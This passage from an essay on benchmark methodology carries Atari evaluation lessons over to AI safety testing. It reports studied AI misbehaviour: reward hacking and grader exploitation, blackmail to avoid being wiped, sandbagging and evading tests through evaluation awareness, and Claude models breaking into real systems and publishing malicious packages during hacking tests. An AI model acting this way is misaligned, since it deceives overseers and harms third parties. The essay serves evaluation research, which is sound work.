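| 400 in place of 40 | 50.65 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0 in place of 0.2 | 5.63 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

An extraordinary score on one game can multiply the mean without changing the interquartile mean (IQM). The median is also unaffected by that score, but an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering the median. To compute the IQM, researchers pool the runs from all games and average the middle half of the scores. With 10 runs on each of 26 games, they drop the 65 lowest and 65 highest scores and average the other 130. The IQM also varies less than the median between samples of runs, so researchers can detect the same improvement with far fewer runs.

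However, trimming can hide failures. *SUN* (2026) compares several methods for exploring unfamiliar environments. One version ranked second by IQM but fifth by median, because it collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes and the IQM left those runs out. To keep such failures visible, Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1. Every failure adds to the gap, and very high scores cannot offset it because any score above 1 counts as a shortfall of zero. In the example, the shortfalls are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and three zeros, so the gap is 0.475.

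Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting a confidence interval with every average. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. They calculate it with a bootstrap, which imitates new experiments by reusing the existing runs. If each game has 10 runs, a program makes 10 random draws from them, returning each run before the next draw, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the IQM of the drawn scores and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This worked well with 10 runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

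### Which games are in the average

The bootstrap redraws runs but keeps the same games, so its interval describes how the agent would do with new training runs on those games, not on other games. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, using the IQM and bootstrap intervals, and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the subset. Researchers often use a subset to save computing time, and they do not all use the same one.

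Castro concludes that researchers should pay less attention to aggregate scores and analyse results game by game. An average can't show where an algorithm gained or why, and the best settings differ from game to game. This is good advice for understanding an algorithm, but anyone choosing between two agents still needs a way to combine the results. Comparing the agents separately on each of 57 games also creates its own selection problem. If they are equally good on every game, about three of the 57 comparisons will still look significant at the usual 5% level.

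Researchers have proposed ways to combine results without averaging. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, a graph of the share of runs that score above each level, which shows both failures and exceptional results. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) treats each game as a voter that ranks the agents. On data from Atari agents, one voting method reached the correct overall ranking more efficiently than Elo, the rating system used in chess. A vote gives a score of 40 no more weight than a narrow win, so James Bond can't dominate the result, but this also hides how badly an agent failed.

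### Error bars for language models

The usual starting point for this work on language models is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of s. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 percentage points and an interval from about 72% to 88%.

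Related questions make this interval too narrow. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong. Accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error on one such test, DROP. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when both took the same test. The models tend to do badly on the same questions, and subtracting their scores on each question removes this shared variation. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls by about 29%.

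Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the standard formula for confidence intervals fails on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are that small because each task is expensive to build.

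The grader adds uncertainty that none of these formulas includes. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for about 73% of the variance in the average rating. In this study and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than they should have been. Adding questions does not solve this, because a lenient judge is lenient on the new questions too. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the error by 49% but cost nine times as much.

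A narrow interval also doesn't protect against wrong grades. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the error from the benchmark's own tests.

As with the Atari games, the interval depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider class of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider class is less certain, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without a clear difference on the wider class. Safety decisions nearly always depend on the wider class, because attackers aren't limited to the tester's questions.

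### Unpublished attempts on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that its operators let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its release of Llama 4. (Some of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.)

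To measure the effect of luck, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The identical copies' scores had error ranges of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

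Real versions of a model differ, so some of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine. A company can fairly release the version that did best, as long as it tests that version again and publishes the new score. Singh and colleagues propose that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the company offered to the public. If the two differed in a safety evaluation, the result would be evidence about the wrong model.

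### Keeping the best result in a capability test

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers often want the best result, because an attacker will keep whichever method works. They should use the maximum score but correct it for luck.

Suppose a tester tries ten ways of prompting a model to break into the practice network, with 20 attempts each, and the true success rate is 30% for all of them. The highest-scoring method will average about 46%. If the tester runs that method again with fresh attempts, the result will average 30%. If one method really is better, the fresh test will confirm it. The report should give the new success rate, the number of methods tried and the number of attempts with each. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven AI research tasks, similarly reports the mean over repeated runs as its main result and the best run separately.

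A genuine success still counts even if later attempts fail. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, 20 more attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. The tester should check the original record for a leaked answer or a hacked grader. If the success was real, the model has the ability, even if it rarely shows it. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a procedure reports a false success 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. A failure hardly changes those odds when even a capable model rarely succeeds.

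To estimate how well a method would work on new networks, the tester should tune it on some networks and test it on others. This split is unnecessary if the test represents an attacker who can practice on a copy of the target, but the result then applies only to targets that attackers can copy and practice on.

### Rare misbehaviour and zero failures

Trimming is a poor choice for an alignment evaluation meant to find rare misbehaviour, because it can discard the very cases that matter. Suppose a grader rates 1,000 transcripts from 0 for harmless to 10 for severe, and gives 990 of them a 0 and the other ten a 10. The median and the IQM are both 0, the same as for a model that never misbehaved. The mean is 0.1, but it would also be 0.1 if 100 transcripts had a trivial rating of 1 and the rest had a 0. The tester should report the number of severe cases and describe them.

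In safety audits, selection has the opposite effect and makes failure rates look too low. If a developer releases whichever version had the fewest failures in an audit, that result was probably partly luck, and the version needs a new audit.

Often the audit finds no failures at all. If each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the probability of N clean trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

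upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses this formula, with a choice of confidence levels, to certify reinforcement-learning agents. For large N the limit is close to 3/N.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

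A model that passes all 300 trials could still fail about once in every 100 uses. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) states that "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count," and reports a case with 0 failures in 20.

The limit holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If 300 prompts consist of 30 questions with ten paraphrases each, and a model always treats the paraphrases alike, the tester has only 30 independent trials and an upper limit of 9.5%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives similar limits for multi-step tasks and warns against presenting them as unconditional claims of safety, because a change in the assumptions can alter the limits substantially.

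Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a test has 520 prompts, as many as AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, and the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts the odds only to 77% of what they were. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean trials could not halve the odds. Kaur suggests that testers look for methods that make an unsafe model fail much more often than a safe one, since a few such trials can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts.

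Testers can also learn something from prompts that did not produce a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, either from many sampled answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries will usually look safe in a single test, but it shows up in this measure. They then extend the pattern of the most dangerous prompts to a larger number of prompts:

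ln(1/n) = a · ψ + b, where ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Here p is the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and a and b come from a straight line fitted to the test's ten most dangerous prompts, whose results an IQM would discard.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues' forecasts still had large errors, and they rely on the test prompts coming from the same population as the real ones.

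All these methods require the tester to know which failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead puts an upper limit on the probability that the next session contains a new kind of failure. The method remains valid however often the tester checks the result, so stopping at a favourable moment does not bias it. The Good–Turing estimate, a simple way to estimate the same probability, divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 3,000 coding sessions contain 12 types of failure that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next session brings a new type is about 0.4%. Trimming those 12 sessions as outliers would reduce the estimate to zero.

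## Why the revised settings were only partly adopted

By 2018, Atari researchers had published remedies for memorised play, signals that a life was lost, shortened action lists and selective reporting of runs. Most later work adopted some of these remedies and ignored others, often without saying so, so two scores for the same game can still come from different test settings.

### What the new settings did to Rainbow

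When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the recommended settings, its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% of the world record, a drop almost as large as the gap between Rainbow and DQN. Its mean fell from 24.10% to 17.09%, and it beat the world record in one game instead of two.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. The team could train only once on most games, but on the 14 games where it trained five times, the median varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

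The settings may not explain the whole fall, though. Rainbow's original figure came from the best network found during training. Toromanoff and colleagues avoided this selection bias by averaging 100 consecutive training episodes. They also wrote their own version of Rainbow. The gap between Rainbow and DQN was measured on five-minute games and the fall on 30-minute games, so the two are only roughly comparable.

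The figures still show why a researcher might hesitate to switch. A new agent tested under the recommended settings would have had to be about 60% better than Rainbow just to match Rainbow's published 4.20%.

### Which settings spread

Sticky actions spread furthest, helped by Dopamine, a Google software library with ready-made versions of four agents (DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN). The original papers on all four used no sticky actions and ended training episodes at each lost life. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) reversed both choices in the library's default settings. They kept the shortened action lists because Gym, the standard software for connecting agents to games, supplied them.

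Gym's settings changed several times. This table combines Gym's older documentation with the current list in the Farama Foundation's *Environments*. The foundation maintains the ALE and Gymnasium, Gym's successor.

| Version of a game | Frame skip | Chance of repeating the last action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Random, 2 to 4 | 25% | Shortened list |
| v4 | Random, 2 to 4 | 0% | Shortened list |
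| NoFrameskip-v4 | None | 0% | Shortened list |
| v5, from September 2021 | 5 | 25% | All 18 |
| v5, since February 2022 | 4 | 25% | Shortened list |

The v4 environments dropped the sticky actions of v0, so a higher version number did not always mean a stricter test. The names could also be misleading, since "AdventureDeterministic-v0" had a fixed frame skip but still repeated the previous action 25% of the time.

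The ALE's developers introduced v5 to implement Machado and colleagues' recommendations, and in the release post for ALE 0.7 they suggested that users switch to it. Five months later they changed its frame skip and went back to the shortened action lists. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* give the reason as "to align with the post-DQN literature". The name stayed the same, so two papers that report results on "Pong-v5" may have used different action lists. The Farama Foundation still describes v5 as following Machado and colleagues' best practices, although those include using all 18 actions.

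In 2025 the foundation cut the number of registered game versions from 960 to 210. It kept two for each game, v5 and NoFrameskip-v4. NoFrameskip-v4 has no sticky actions, and the foundation calls it the most popular version.

The emulator's own default had little influence. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the ALE has repeated actions with a probability of 25% by default since version 0.5.0, released in June 2015. But most researchers use the emulator through another library, which can set the probability to zero. EnvPool, a library built for speed, does so by default and also uses the shortened action lists.

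Libraries also differ in how they treat lost lives. Castro found in 2025 that losing a life ends an episode by default in CleanRL and StableBaselines3, but not in Dopamine or Gymnasium.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) followed all three recommendations in *Deep Double Q-learning*, using sticky actions, all 18 actions and game over as the only end signal. They observe that most research with sticky actions still uses shortened action lists, which should make the games easier. Few recent papers follow all three recommendations, and this one shares an author with the paper that made them.

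### What recent agents report

In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) describe BTR, an agent that adds six improvements to Rainbow and trains on a desktop computer. They used sticky actions and gave the agent no information about lives. To find out how much withholding that information mattered, they also trained BTR with it. In those runs, play continued after a lost life, but the training data marked the death as the end of an episode.

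On a standard subset of five games, where 1 is the human tester's level, BTR's IQM was 7.74 without life information and 12.18 with it. Life information tripled BTR's score in Q\*bert, from 42,927 to 130,348, but did not change its score in Double Dunk. Clark and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare results obtained with life information to those obtained without it.

They had a practical reason to check, because the developers of a rival agent, PQN, had published results only with life information, reporting an IQM of 3.86. Comparing that with BTR's ordinary score would have made BTR look twice as good as PQN, but when both agents had life information, BTR scored more than three times as high, even though PQN had trained on twice as many frames.

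Clark and colleagues did not adopt every recommendation. They report the best evaluation from each training run, "as is standard", although Machado and colleagues had warned against this. Their list of game settings also leaves out which actions the agent could use.

Other researchers have published results under both old and new rules. Ecoffet and colleagues noticed that many papers still used no-op starts, so they tested Go-Explore with both no-op starts and sticky actions to make its test at least as hard as anyone else's. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduced the agent MEME, reports separate results with and without sticky actions. In Bank Heist, MEME averaged 45,020 points with sticky actions after a billion frames, about half its record-breaking score and well short of the human record.

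### Why researchers kept the old settings

Rerunning old agents takes a lot of computing time. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics processor for each game, or more than a year for a single run of one algorithm on the full set. Nagarajan and colleagues estimate that their experiments took between 8 and 13 processor-years. Hardware and software have improved, but Rainbow still takes 35 hours per game on the desktop computer that Clark and colleagues used. One run on 57 games would take 83 days, and five runs would take almost 14 months.

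Most researchers therefore copy the published scores of older agents, so they need the older settings to make a fair comparison. Each paper that uses those settings adds more scores that can be compared fairly only under them. In the reversal of v5, the software's developers changed the defaults to fit the literature, and researchers who accept those defaults publish more results of the same kind.

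Copying scores is also risky because different systems can share a name. On the same five games, Clark and colleagues list an IQM of 3.58 for the full version of Rainbow and 1.27 for Dopamine's version. Dopamine's version leaves out three of Rainbow's six components and was tested under stricter rules, so the gap reflects differences in both the agent and the test. BTR's score is about twice that of the full version and six times that of Dopamine's, so its reported advantage over "Rainbow" depends on which score is copied.

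### When an old setting is good enough

The old settings do less harm when researchers run every agent themselves under the same rules and only want to rank them. When Castro and colleagues switched sticky actions on, scores usually fell, but Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN. The 30-minute time limit is also harmless in many games. Across more than 1,000 training runs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that in 37 of 57 games no test episode reached the limit.

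The recommended values do not suit every test either. *MinAtar* (2019) describes a set of simplified Atari-style games in which each move takes the player further than in the originals, so a repeated action can do more damage. The paper therefore lowers the probability of a repeat from 25% to 10%.

Some researchers prefer a deterministic game because they can repeat an experiment exactly. This is a weak reason to avoid sticky actions, because a program can produce the same "random" repeats every time if it starts from the same seed (the number that determines them). The ALE's developers fixed a fault in this part of the software in 2021.

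Rankings are not always stable, however. In Seaquest, C51 was well ahead of the other three agents under their published settings, but IQN led under Dopamine's defaults. Castro and colleagues had also changed how much the agents explored, so the experiment does not show which change reversed the order. Even a stable ranking cannot support a claim about an agent's absolute level, such as that it beats a human record, because that claim depends on the score itself being sound.

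### Revising a safety evaluation

Testers of language models also have to choose between improving a test and keeping its results comparable over time. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, kept its low token limit for time-horizon estimates but also published results with a higher limit. The best models' horizons were about seven times as long with the higher limit. Anyone who compared an old model tested with one limit to a new model tested with the other would mistake the effect of the limit for a difference between the models.

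Suppose testers replace their practice network with a harder one. An old model broke into the original in 40% of attempts, and a new model breaks into the replacement in 35%, so the new model looks slightly weaker. If the testers rerun the old model on the replacement and it succeeds in only 15% of attempts, they learn that the success rate on the same network has more than doubled. Without the rerun, they could miss the growth in a dangerous capability that the test is meant to detect.

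The same mistake can make a model look better behaved than its predecessor. When Anthropic made its Petri scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic steps, partly because some of them missed the opportunity. A developer who compared a new model's results on the revised scenarios with an old model's results on the original ones could report an improvement where there was none.

Rerunning an evaluation is usually much cheaper for language models than for Atari agents. A new Atari protocol normally means training the agent again, but a finished language model can be tested again without retraining. At the institute's average of $10 per run, five attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks would cost about $5,000, so cost is a weak reason to compare a developer's new model with old figures. Human baselines are the exception, because testers have to recruit and pay people again.

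Testers can rerun an old model only while it is available. Atari researchers can retrain DQN from its published description, but outsiders can't recreate a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn. Developers should therefore keep a few old models usable for testers, with their original tools and settings.

Revising a test can also change what a safety threshold means. If a company has promised extra safeguards once a model succeeds in 50% of attempts, a harder test delays those safeguards and an easier one brings them forward, even though the written policy stays the same. The company should use the reruns to set a new threshold before it tests the next model.

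### What to publish with each version

The Atari experience suggests four things that testers should publish whenever they revise an evaluation:

- **Every setting, including those left at their defaults.** For a language model, these include the system prompt, tools, limits, number of attempts and grader. Readers can't be expected to know what a library's default was on the day of the test.
- **The exact version of the code.** Bugs change scores too. The Farama Foundation corrected the end-of-game signal in Chopper Command in 2022. Between September 2024 and February 2025, another fault set the strength of paddle movements to zero for people who controlled the emulator directly from C++. Any change that can affect scores should also bring a new version name, which v5 did not get.
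- **Results for reference systems on both the old and the new version.** Dopamine's developers ran their four agents five times on each of 60 games and released the trained networks and logs. Safety testers should include both weak and strong models, because a revision may not affect them equally, as the text messages in *AtariBench* did not.
- **A date after which nobody should compare new results with scores from the old version.** Until then, testers can report both. Without such a date, an old version can remain in use for years, as NoFrameskip-v4 has.

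If safety testers publish their tasks, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, a difficulty Atari researchers did not have. Testers can instead publish the settings and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the task files that changes if anyone alters them. Outsiders can't recover the tasks from the hash, but an auditor with access to the files can use it to confirm that two models took the same test.

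## Models that recognise a test or hold back

An auditor can use a hash to confirm that two models took the same test, but the hash can't show whether either model behaved as it would in real use. Atari researchers never had to check this, because their agents always tried for the highest score. A language model may do well on a safety test because it recognised the test, or do badly on a capability test because it held back.

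### What Atari agents lacked

Atari agents such as DQN had no use outside the benchmark, so they had no deployment to tell apart from the test. A low score could mean that training had gone badly, but not that the agent was hiding what it could do.

A language model trains on text that includes descriptions of AI tests, so it may recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. It may then behave differently during the test than it does later with real users.

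The Atari remedies do little about models that recognise a test. Sticky actions stopped the Brute because its stored button presses no longer matched the game, but a model can recognise a contrived situation without relying on an exact sequence. A tester can change the names, dates and files in the off-switch test on every run, but each version still contains an operator who happens to reveal the shutdown where the model can read about it. Newly written tasks prevent recall but leave the situation just as artificial. Starting from real conversations or code makes a test harder to recognise, though a judge model could still pick out most of the audits in Kissane and colleagues' study.

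### How researchers measure awareness

The most common way to check whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

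In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it was likely to be part of a benchmark, and used the share of "test" answers as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

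Protocol choices also affected these figures. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions to suit GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate another model's awareness by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The results also depended on which model had written the real transcripts. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as most like real use, and which model wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Having the model under test rewrite up to nine of the last messages barely reduced this effect. The effect matters for tests that begin with real conversations, because an older model wrote most of the text given to the new model.

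Asking a model directly whether it is being tested estimates what it can recognise when prompted to look. It may recognise far fewer tests unprompted. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, an assumption that Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

Researchers can instead search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests containing them rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower bounds on how often the models recognised a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

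Researchers look for unspoken awareness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Some train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports probes that reached an AUROC of up to 0.86 and worked even where the models' own answers were little better than guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model may distinguish tests internally while rarely mentioning the difference. Its tests were standard benchmark questions and its real prompts came from WildChat, so a probe could separate them partly by format. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model represents the idea of being tested.

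*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating a model's activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The descriptions can be wrong because training doesn't require them to be true, so the researchers checked them with other methods.

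Anthropic has since applied such tools to whole audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model concluded that Mythos had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The post objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better or worse than it is.

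### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in a programming task that tempts a model to cheat, by adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

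This was a quick experiment on one task, and the post calls its results very tentative, but they suggest that a new version of a model can react to such a cue when the previous one did not. Across a set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, a third of the rate of the next best model. But when peralice gave it a task from an ordinary programming benchmark with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaw. A low cheating rate on obvious traps may therefore be weak evidence about cheating elsewhere.

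Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. The language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied Gemini in three sets of scenarios. In one, Gemini had 15 attempts to guess a number from unreliable hints but could also open the file containing the number. In another, it could blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped. A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and noted whether Gemini treated the scenario as artificial and, if so, what it took the scenario to be.

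Overall, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly reasoned that the scenario was artificial as when it did not. Within the runs where it did, it behaved better than usual when it thought the scenario was a trap or a safety test and worse when it thought it was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. In some runs it identified an ethics test and manipulated the data anyway. These are correlations, so the model's reading of the scenario may not have caused its actions.

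To test for a cause, researchers can change the activations directly, which they call steering. They add a direction v, which they associate with awareness, to the model's internal state h:

new h = h + λ · v

Here λ sets the strength of the change. Google DeepMind's team cites a Claude Opus system card in which the model misbehaved more when steering reduced its remarks about being tested. We would expect this if the model had been behaving well because it thought it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports the reverse for a much smaller model. Steering it towards "test" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "real use" lowered it by the same amount. Random changes of the same kind had no effect.

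Steering can give misleading results because the chosen direction may overlap with one that controls refusals, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out. Awareness and refusals would then change together even if neither affected the other.

Plain instructions sometimes work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers built to produce a marker in response to signs of a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but saying that it was in deployment had much less effect. This may be because developers can also test a deployed model.

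A rough calculation shows how much awareness could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m when it takes a situation for real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises a share p of tests and mistakes a share q of real conversations for tests, then

rate in the test = (1 − p) · m
rate in real use = (1 − q) · m

A model that distinguishes tests from real conversations with an AUROC of about 0.88 could recognise 80% of tests and wrongly suspect 20% of real conversations. If it misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does, it will misbehave in 2% of tests and 8% of real conversations. A model that ignores its suspicions would misbehave at the same rate in both, so the test would not distort the result. If a model behaves worse in apparent simulations, the test would overstate the problem. Testers can't distinguish these cases by counting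 how often a model mentions tests, so they also need to compare its behaviour when its awareness of being tested is raised and lowered.

Test awareness may also reflect sycophancy, or eagerness to meet a user's expectations, rather than scheming. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models became better at spotting signs of a test after training that made them more sycophantic. Steering one model with features linked to sycophancy raised its awareness about as much as steering it with features linked to scheming. A model that misbehaves in a staged scenario may therefore be doing what the researchers seem to want.

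According to Google DeepMind's team, whether steering is worth trying depends on how the model behaves in the test without it. If the model behaves perfectly but misbehaves once steering has reduced its awareness of being tested, the tester has found something to report, even though it might be a side effect of the steering. If the model misbehaves at first and improves after steering, that is only weak evidence that it would behave well in real use.

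### Sandbagging and weak elicitation

In a capability test, the concern is that a model will sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Developers have begun to check for this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Models can underperform selectively when asked to. In *AI Sandbagging* (2025), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping up their performance on general questions. The result doesn't show whether they would do this unprompted.

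Further training can often restore the missing performance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a few correct solutions to prompts without the password was often enough to restore their full ability. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers could only grade the models' answers.

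Detecting sandbagging is harder than removing it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues in a group led by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a contest between two teams. One team trained several models, some of them to underperform, and the other tried to identify which ones but couldn't do so reliably. Training on even a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

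A rise in score after training is weak evidence of sandbagging, because the model may have scored below its ability on the first test for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the answer format, lacking a tool or giving up early. Suppose a model's success rate on the practice network rises from 30% to 60% after a little training. If a comparable model with no sign of sandbagging rises from 35% to 55% after the same training, most of the first model's gain probably has another cause.

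For decisions about safeguards, the higher score matters more than the reason the model first scored lower. A developer who trains the model on similar tasks and plans for the 60% score is protected whether the cause was sandbagging or weak elicitation. Atari researchers had this protection with almost no extra work, because their agents trained on the test games from the start. The reason matters more when a developer wants to trust the model with other work, since a model that hides its ability in one test may do so in others.

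A score well below chance is more informative than one that is merely low. A model that guesses on a test with four choices per question gets about 25% right. On 200 questions, a score of 15% would be more than three standard deviations below that, which suggests either that the model recognised right answers and avoided them or that the grader is faulty. A score at or above 25% doesn't rule out sandbagging.

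All three studies used models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform. A model that learned to underperform on its own might respond differently to further training, but these experiments didn't test this.

### When a model takes real systems for a test

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test, which caused damage in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet.

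| Model | How it interpreted the situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept calling the internet a simulation | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database |
| Internal research model | Checked whether the internet was real and decided it was a copy | Got into a third party's system, then stopped when it realised the system was real |
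| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered user records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated outside machines as part of the exercise | Broke into one after repeatedly trying to abandon the task |

In its first account, in July, Anthropic covered three of these incidents and said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, the company thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased and their actions as reckless, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

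The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic gave separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly identified the systems as real after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%, so in these replays, what it wrote about its situation was a poor predictor of what it did next. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

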